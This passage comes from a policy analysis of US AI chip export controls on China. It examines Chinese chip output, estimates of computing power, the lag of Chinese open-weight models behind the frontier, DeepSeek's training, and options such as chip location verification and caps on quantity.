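| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | about 380,000 |

The five named Chinese makers had 47% of the market, and IDC tracks six more, so the domestic share was probably above half. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier. Cambricon is well behind the 2026 target of 500,000 chips that Tom's Hardware reported in *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

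Market share by number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, because IDC counts a slow card and a fast one equally. IDC also did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia sold very few licensed H200s in that period, so most of the 678,000 chips were probably weaker cards that needed no licence, or chips that arrived by unofficial routes. Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

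### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

Jensen Huang blames the controls for Huawei's rise. In *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out. On this view, the controls let Huawei gain customers it could not have won in open competition.

Defenders of the controls reply that self-reliance was already Chinese policy, with national chip funds set up in 2014 and 2019. They also argue that restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory hold Huawei back more than a protected market helps it.

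The history partly supports both sides. China did have a policy of self-reliance, but if Huang's 95% is roughly right, eight years of that policy had hardly affected Nvidia's position. Chinese buyers switched in large numbers only after the controls made American supply unreliable. Huawei is also a poor example of self-reliance before controls, because the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019, the year Huawei launched the first Ascend 910.

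The best evidence suggests that supply, not demand, now limits Huawei's Ascend output. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that the 910C had sold out. Xu said in the autumn that Ascend supply was far below domestic demand and urged suppliers to produce more, faster. If demand were the limit, Huawei would have unsold chips and falling prices. Selling more H200s to China in 2026 would therefore probably not have reduced Ascend production much that year.

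Memory controls have visibly affected Huawei's chips, since half of its 2026 output is a chip with less than half the H200's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

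Huang's argument is stronger in the long term. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, which it can spend on better designs and suppliers. Chinese developers are also improving Ascend's software, as Nvidia warned they would. But Beijing itself now protects Huawei's market, so lifting US limits on chip sales would no longer undo most of these gains.

Future changes in supply could help settle the dispute. If Ascend output rises along with CXMT's HBM production, memory was the main limit. If both governments allow Nvidia to sell large numbers of chips in China and Huawei then loses orders or has to cut prices, protection from Nvidia mattered more than current evidence suggests.

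Restrictions on chipmaking machines could also encourage Chinese substitutes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers now have guaranteed demand, as Huawei does, but an EUV machine is much harder to replace than an AI chip.

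## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The controls have almost certainly left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. Their effect on the quality of Chinese models looks smaller and is harder to measure. The controls have done little to stop foreign companies from using those models.

### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production.

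Counting by owner gives a lower figure. Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and found it had fallen over time. That count covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. It probably misses most smuggled chips, because their recorded buyers are outside China.

Smuggling is also the largest source of uncertainty about China's total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million, depending on the amount smuggled.

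Chinese figures are lower still. A Chinese industry conference put national capacity in June 2025 at 788 million trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 800,000 H100s, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). IDC expected the equivalent of about 1.05 million by the end of the year. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them, and without those chips Epoch's total would be about 1.3 million, which is reasonably close.

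All these figures count chips by arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that this is not a full measure of performance. A million H20s count as only 150,000 H100s, but they can read memory as fast as 1.2 million H100s. China's inference capacity is therefore probably greater than its share suggests.

The counts by location and owner also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group includes everything available to Chinese firms and still projects that the American lead will peak at seven to one in 2027 if the United States loosens its policy. Other recent estimates are similar. Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine.

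The gap between individual data centres can be wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to assess a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. It estimates that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment but only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The difference matters for training, which is easiest when all the chips are in one place.

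Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes about 20 months, so by this measure the sevenfold gap puts China's hardware more than a year and a half behind.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of catching up with the US soon. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that month that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put huge amounts into research. He gave Chinese companies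 at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years.

Chip sellers have sometimes been more optimistic. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from August 2025 that Huawei and other Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American limits. Huawei benefits if customers believe that, and a year later its chairman complained that supply fell far short of demand. The developers' accounts are more convincing because admitting a shortage does not help their reputation with customers or investors.

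### How far behind the models are

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through their developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable way to compare China with the United States, though an imperfect one because some Chinese developers keep their largest models closed.

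The usual way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to count the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to score as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

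The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two Chinese models and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

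The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to them, so the private figure is probably more reliable.

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | about 3 |
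| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The last two rows are older than the others, but nearly all the figures are well under a year, and all are well below the 20-month hardware delay.

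These figures measure how long ago American labs reached a given level, not how long Chinese labs will need to reach the current one. They also leave out American models available to only a few organisations, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. A comparison limited to public models would have excluded Mythos Preview and made the gap look smaller.

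### Why the model gap is smaller than the hardware gap

A single training run needs only a small part of a country's computing power. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. Two million H100s provide 17.5 billion chip-hours a year, so that run would use about 0.016% of China's annual capacity. A run a hundred times as large would use only 1.6%. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues more generally that export controls affect individual training runs less than they affect a whole ecosystem. Most of the shortage falls on other work, such as running experiments and serving users.

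Matching an existing model also takes less computing power than developing it first. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a developer that matched a model six months after its release would need only about 58% as much as the original developer. It would also run fewer failed experiments, because it would know from the start that the result was possible and often roughly how to get it.

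Some Chinese developers have trained their models through distillation, sending large numbers of questions to stronger American models and training their own on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together carried out more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

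Distillation cannot explain all of the progress in Chinese AI. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3. Good answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, especially for teaching a model to reason or use tools. But the developer still has to train a strong base model first, which takes chips and skill.

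Rented chips also help, since Chinese companies can train models in Malaysia on chips that do not count towards China's share by location.

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

Both sides cite DeepSeek more than any other example. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, says the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

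Many people took that as the cost of building a leading model. The paper excludes earlier research and experiments from the figure, which also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. On that estimate, the final run used about 4% of them.

DeepSeek-V3 still took far fewer GPU-hours to train than Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for which Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek's model also scored better on most of the tests in the paper. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, about one-eleventh of the 405 billion that Llama uses. The mixture-of-experts design can therefore account for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours.

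The controls forced DeepSeek to become more efficient in one respect. To cope with the H800's slower link, its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication and limited how many servers each token's data could travel to. The larger saving, from V3's mixture-of-experts design, is harder to credit to the controls, because cheaper training appeals to any developer. Google and the French company Mistral had published mixture-of-experts models before V3, and neither had trouble buying chips.

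In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 showed that a company with a modest supply of older chips could get close to the frontier, at least for a while. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, R1's results encouraged the argument that a leading developer no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which would undermine the case for controlling them. That argument goes too far, because American labs could also use the methods DeepSeek published, and an efficient method gives better results with more chips.

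DeepSeek released only updates to V3 until V4 came out in April 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. One would expect the controls to have effects like these, though a new model can be late for many reasons.

V4 was nevertheless very competitive at release. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same index as Raschka, puts V3 at 9.8 months behind the first closed model at its level and V4 Pro at only 2.2 months behind. But V4 Pro was one of the two models that AISI found to be four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, which suggests that a model with a good general score can still be weaker in some areas.

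DeepSeek's record also shows how much these measurements vary. One analysis finds the widest gap with V3, while *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap around the release of R1, only a month after V3. One strong release can move the figure by several months, so any single quarter's figure is weak evidence on its own.

### Who uses Chinese models

Chip controls have the least effect on the spread of open-weight models. A company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own servers, with whatever chips it can buy. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services have helped Chinese models spread in this way.

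The House committees on homeland security and on China spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

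The third company was Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the three companies' uses.

The committees chose these companies, so their experience doesn't show how common the practice is. Spending data wouldn't show this either, because it doesn't include free downloads. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer.

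That also limits what the developers gain. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Widespread use of their models gives them influence and attracts outside developers who improve the models, but so far it has brought in little money for chips. The House Homeland Security Committee says this is starting to change, because new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

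The chip shortage may have encouraged Chinese companies to give their models away. A developer that can't serve the whole world from its own data centres can still reach users who run the model on their own chips. Companies had other reasons too. The Chinese government promotes open-source AI, and a little-known developer can build a reputation much faster with a free model.

Price and flexibility seem to matter most to users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground mainly in repetitive automation, where a company needs a cheap model that does one job reliably. Closed labs may keep the lead in work where they can train directly on feedback from users. If so, a model several months behind can be adequate for a large share of the market, and widening the gap by a few more months would barely reduce its use.

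### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls. China's low share of computing power is consistent with effective controls, but it could also result from a lack of money or from the American building boom. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy that also calls for expanding computing power in the United States and its partner countries. If that expansion succeeded, it would lower China's share even if the controls did nothing.

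Nvidia's sales allow a crude estimate of the controls' effect. Chinese customers provided 21% of its revenue in 2022, the year the controls began. If China had kept getting about 20% of new AI computing power and other countries had divided the rest as they do now, the United States would have 64% instead of 72%, and its lead over China would be about threefold instead of sevenfold. At the growth rate above, China's hardware would be about 12 months behind instead of 20.

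That probably overstates the effect, because it assumes Chinese companies would have raised their spending as fast as American ones. In written testimony for a House hearing, the researcher Kyle Chan attributed Chinese labs' shortage of computing power to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. But the two causes are hard to separate, since a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to budget for them.

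There isn't even a crude estimate of this kind for model quality. More chips might not have produced much better models. Amazon faces no limits on buying chips and owns far more of them than any Chinese developer, but Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Rhodium Group has projected the American lead in computing power in 2030 under a stricter policy and under a looser one in which Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The table gives the projections.

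| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls more than triple the lead if Chinese production grows slowly, but add much less if it grows quickly. The model assumes Chinese production is the same under both policies, while opponents of controls argue that strict controls speed it up. If they are right, the fair comparison is between a lead of 17 or 5 under strict controls and one closer to 5 under loose controls, and the benefit of strict controls could disappear.

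### The case that the controls worked

China has many skilled AI researchers, plenty of electricity and a government that treats AI as a priority. But it has perhaps a seventh of America's computing power, and its own developers name chips as a main constraint. On this view, the small gap between Chinese models and the leading ones is misleading, because it depends on methods and outputs that Chinese labs take from the leaders. Chinese labs can stay close this way without ever being able to overtake them.

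Supporters also expect hardware to matter more in future. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more of the work of AI research, a country with more chips can in effect employ more researchers and run more experiments at once. The American advantage in computing power would then let the United States make faster progress, and also run more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its armed forces.

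Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies compete. This is a serious worry because if a leading American lab had a tenth of its country's computing power, it would have about 7% of the world total, less than China's 10%. But pooling would be difficult in practice, because the Chinese chips are spread over many sites and incompatible types, and most are busy serving customers.

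If this case is right, the gap should widen as the United States closes the remaining routes to its chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Loosening the controls should narrow the gap. The think tank CFR calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The AI company Anthropic likewise predicts that Chinese developers will be competitive near the frontier in 2028 if the United States loosens its restrictions or fails to build on its lead. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it would benefit commercially from the tighter controls it recommends.

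The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American AI companies cracking down on their Chinese rivals' tactics at the same time as the government. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to fewer chips and how much to less distillation.

### The case that they failed

The controls were meant to keep the US lead in technology with military uses as large as possible. After four years of increasingly strict rules, Chinese models appear closer to the American frontier than they were in late 2024, and American companies have built them into their products. The Cipher Brief and the American Action Forum cite DeepSeek as evidence that better algorithms can make up for missing chips. The American Action Forum adds that weak enforcement and intermediaries let buyers get around the rules, while American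 firms bear compliance costs and may lose customers to foreign competitors.

Cybersecurity is the most damaging example. Zhipu is on the Entity List, but the House Homeland Security Committee reports that the US standards agency NIST identified one of its models as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations to date. Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the committee says that removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power.

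Zhipu might have reached this capability sooner with more chips, as defenders of the controls can argue, but a delay of a few months is a modest benefit if the capability then becomes available to everyone. The argument also can't be tested, and a policy is hard to evaluate when its supporters can explain any outcome this way.

If critics are right that the controls have failed, the gap should stay at roughly three to six months, or shrink, even as enforcement tightens, and a Chinese company should before long train a leading model entirely on Chinese chips. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C, they could in theory repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in about three days,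 so raw speed is no obstacle to training a large model in China. It is harder to keep so many chips working together for months with immature software. DeepSeek's earlier failure to complete a run on Ascend chips suggests that this was still a serious problem in 2025.

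## What vendors' responses imply for compute governance

The standard argument for governing AI through hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so governments can rarely stop them from spreading. A chip is a physical object, and its owner can keep other people away from it. The paper gives four properties that make chips easier to control:

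- Detectability: a large AI cluster needs a big building and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and compare their specifications.
- Supply chain concentration: a few companies dominate the essential steps, as ASML does with EUV machines.

Sastry and colleagues published their paper after the first two rounds of US chip controls, when smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud access were already known ways around the controls. They warned that "squeezing one part of the supply chain puts pressure on other parts", and nearly three years of evidence since then show how much that pressure matters.

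### How the four properties held up

Data centres have remained detectable, but individual chips have not. Researchers could estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre from satellite images, yet nobody knows how many smuggled chips China has. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025, but estimates vary widely. Power use can also reveal a data centre, but Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study of how often such monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

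Excluding Chinese buyers made Nvidia's best chips scarce and expensive in China, though Beijing's import limits also contributed. It did not stop those who paid smugglers or rented chips abroad. Whoever holds a chip can always keep others from using it, but after a few resales the holder may be someone Washington cannot influence.

Chips are easy to count, and TPP is easy to calculate, but no single number measures how useful a chip is. A large Intel server CPU has a higher TPP than the H20, even though the H20 is far better at generating text.

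Controls have held up best in manufacturing, where supply is most concentrated. Without EUV machines or a steady supply of foreign HBM, Huawei will produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Distribution is much less concentrated, because chips pass through server makers, dealers and cloud companies in many countries, and most of the known leaks happened there. An important exception is that TSMC made millions of dies that ended up with Huawei, which shows that a manufacturing bottleneck only helps if the company that controls it knows who its real customers are.

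Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms have already made chips an unreliable chokepoint. Sastry and colleagues had anticipated the point about algorithms, arguing that a fixed level of ability takes less computing power over time, but reaching the frontier takes more.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) suggests that controls focus on chips because export agencies already know how to write thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure. That is probably part of the reason, and it helps explain why the early rules relied on data-sheet figures and overlooked inference. But chip controls are easier to enforce than controls on algorithms would be, which is a real advantage.

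### How limits move sales to what they do not measure

When a rule limits one measured quantity, vendors sell more of whatever the rule does not measure. How much the rule achieves depends on how good the best uncontrolled substitute is. The table compares several substitutes with the products they replace or could replace.

| What the rule limits | Substitute | Product replaced | Training speed kept | Text speed kept (one user) |
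|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-chip link | Nvidia A800 | A100 | about 91% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | Nvidia H20 | H100 | 15% | 119% |
| Foreign HBM | Huawei Ascend 950PR | H200 | 51% | 33% |
| Accelerators | Nvidia Vera CPU | H200 | 3% | 25% |
| Shipments to China | Chips rented abroad | The same chips | 100% | 100% |

The A800's training figure assumes that chips spend 20% of each step exchanging data. The other figures compare chips by peak arithmetic speed for training and by memory bandwidth for generating text. They don't account for software, which makes the Huawei chip slower in practice.

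Each time BIS tightened its product rules, Nvidia's legal substitutes got worse for training, but they got worse for text generation only in April 2025, when the H20 also came under a licence requirement. Renting chips required no redesign and preserved full performance throughout.

Chinese companies still had legal workarounds after the October 2023 rule. Nvidia's revenue from China rose sharply the following year, while it was legally selling H20s, and Chinese companies could still legally rent faster chips abroad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore gives the rule too much credit when it says that the rule covered the relevant chips and that smuggling replaced legal workarounds.

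### Whether CPU sales weaken the controls

CPU sales barely weaken the limits on training, since a Vera runs at only 3% of an H200's speed. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving non-AI chips out of compute governance anyway, to avoid burdening ordinary users. Later work on enforcing international agreements, such as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), also excludes CPUs and consumer GPUs and leaves open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement.

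Agents complicate this, because part of their work runs on the CPU. Suppose that an agent with a fast GPU spends a share c of its time on CPU work. If its operator has to use a GPU that is k times slower, the task takes longer by this factor:

Slowdown = c + (1 − c) × k

With a GPU half as fast (k = 2), a chatbot that does almost no CPU work takes twice as long. An agent that spends 65% of its time on tools takes only 1.35 times as long, and one that spends 88% takes 1.12 times as long. On a server with an H200, *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* found that tools took up to 65% of the time for coding tasks and 88% for a chemistry agent working on heavy molecules. The chemistry agent ran about as fast on another server with a strong CPU and a weaker workstation GPU.

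GPU controls slow tool-heavy tasks less than the chips' specifications suggest, but they still limit how many tasks a country can run at once. A task needs the same amount of GPU work however long its tools take, and the GPU can serve other agents while those tools run. A company with half the GPU capacity can therefore run roughly half as many agents, even if each one finishes almost as quickly.

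It is also unclear whether agents shift much of the load onto CPUs. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that GPUs drew 55% to 59% of a server's power, with little difference between coding agents, maths problems and ordinary serving. CPU sales would matter more if agents came to rely on small models that a CPU can run alone, or if vendors gave CPUs much larger matrix units. Regulators could watch for either change, and Sastry and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

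### What more inference would change

Rules based on training compute are more exposed to vendors' responses than chip controls are. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed such thresholds and found that none attaches obligations to inference.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers the rule of thumb that using ten times the computing power to produce an answer is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute. Using 10,000 times the usual computing power per answer is four such tenfold steps, worth about 5⁴, or 625, times the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶, more than 60 times the threshold. Ord cautions that many techniques stop helping well before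 that point.

Export controls limit access to chips, so they can restrict inference as well as training. Heavier use of inference might even make the controls more effective, because a downloaded or stolen model is worth less to someone who lacks the chips to run it. But Ord also points out that inference is easier than training to spread across many sites, which makes it harder to detect.

Commentators draw opposite lessons from this shift. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the United States should tighten its controls because a small advantage in inference can compound as models help with AI research. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls make less sense than they once did if progress now comes from useful applications rather than scaling. That premise looks weak after the leading models' rapid progress in 2026. Useful applications also need chips, particularly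 when agents run for hours.

### Ways to tighten or replace the chip limits

The simplest change would be to restrict more products. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire argues for denying China all AI chips because BIS has few ways to prove that a vendor's certification is false. Vendors would bear most of the cost. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, objected that even the H20 restriction went too far and gave Chinese competitors an opportunity. It called the H20 comparable to the H100, which overlooks the 85% cut in arithmetic speed. The concern about competitors is reasonable in the long run, but for now Huawei has more orders than it can fill.

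A ban on data-centre accelerators would still leave graphics cards unrestricted, and Chinese companies have ordered these by the million. Extending the ban to every advanced chip would cover far more products. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, so most of the newly restricted products would have nothing to do with large-scale AI.

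A cap on total quantity would make redesign less rewarding, because weaker chips would use up the same allowance. But the January 2026 cap is large and applies to each product separately. McGuire cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China. BIS had approved far fewer by May, so the cap probably did not restrict sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) put the limit at almost 900,000 H200 equivalents, more than twice the expected output of China's own factories that year. McGuire also warns that the same formula could allow 2.5 million GB300s, a newer Blackwell product, if BIS extended it to that chip.

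A national cap would need a better measure than TPP alone. About 6,700 H20s have the same total TPP as 1,000 H200s but 5.6 times the memory bandwidth. Buyers who wanted chips for inference would use the whole allowance on H20s unless the cap also counted bandwidth. CNAS considers the existing safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, but counting chips is easier than checking how buyers use them. Every licensed shipment already has to go through an American laboratory, so the chips could be counted there, though smuggled chips would be missed.

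Controls on manufacturing equipment and memory have the best record so far, since a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than a lack of customers does. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would bear much of the cost of stricter equipment rules, so their governments have to agree to them. Chatham House complains that US policy changes make it hard for these partners to plan. CEPA, another think tank, gives the example of a licence that let TSMC ship American tools to its factories in China in early 2026, though those factories make older types of chip.

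The objection that controls encourage Chinese substitutes is weaker for chipmaking machines than for chips, because the machines take far longer to develop. But stricter controls on the machines would take effect slowly, because those that China already owns will keep making chips for years.

Rules for cloud providers reach chips that never enter China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access as a path of least resistance for restricted buyers. Limiting it means supervising how customers build up and use computing power over time, which costs providers more than checking a single shipment. Customers can also stay under a threshold by splitting their work between data centres. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could rent 300 B200s in each of ten unconnected data centres abroad without exceeding the threshold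 at any of them, provided the data centres had no other Chinese customers. The 3,000 scattered chips would be hard to use for training a large model but would work well for inference.

Providers could respond by sharing customer records, although Ansari identifies coordination among providers as the difficult part. They could also look for suspicious activity. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not properly tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

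Regulators lose sight of chips after a sale, which affects all these options, and verification built into the chips would help. Location checks are the most practical version. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends checks based on the timing of messages, backed by physical inspections. According to the report, these would come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and generate leads for investigators, but they also have significant shortcomings. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Inspections probably explain much of the difference in cost.

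Nvidia's industry association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, though Huang's testimony about the company's own tracking tool also suggests that tracking is feasible.

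Vendors may worry more about losing foreign customers' trust. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* presents this as Nvidia's underlying concern. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the act, replies that operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, and that the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region.

Checking what a chip computes is much harder. Ansari describes a design that scatters 10,000 small blocks across a chip, each of which tracks a licensed allowance of computation and can disable part of the chip. Each block would have up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, which might slow the AI chip down. The cheapest approach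 would be to reuse the H100's existing performance counters, but these are accessible through firmware and offer little protection against a hostile owner.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough. If work started now, metering would become useful between 2032 and 2034. By then, Chinese-made chips without American metering may be much more common.

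### Slowing a rival and making AI safer

An export control can slow China's AI development without making AI safer. The US limits do not stop the American companies with the most powerful models from buying as many chips as they can get. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that a permanent limit on a chip's speed does not help people who want to run frontier models safely. They would need a chip that normally runs at full speed and slows only when there is a reason to limit it.

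Slowing a rival could still help indirectly. A larger lead would give American developers more time to test their models, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that countries with the most computing power can use their better models to build defences against weaker ones. Both benefits depend on how the leader uses its lead. The export rules do not require American companies to spend the extra time on testing, and a company competing with other American labs may feel unable to do so.

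A lead also offers limited protection against dangers that appear at a fixed level of ability. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, fewer than some individual smuggling schemes have allegedly moved. Some specialised models need little computing power from the start. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures and used about a hundredth as much training computation as GPT-4.

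Limits that both countries accepted could address these dangers more directly, but each would need to know that the other was complying. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments can rule out secret, dangerous development if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for other purposes. The export controls have made this harder by giving owners of smuggled chips a strong reason to hide them. According to Tavenner, the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips are equivalent to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026, which is roughly the scale of cheating that an agreement would most need to detect. An agreement might have to offer amnesty to the owners of smuggled chips.

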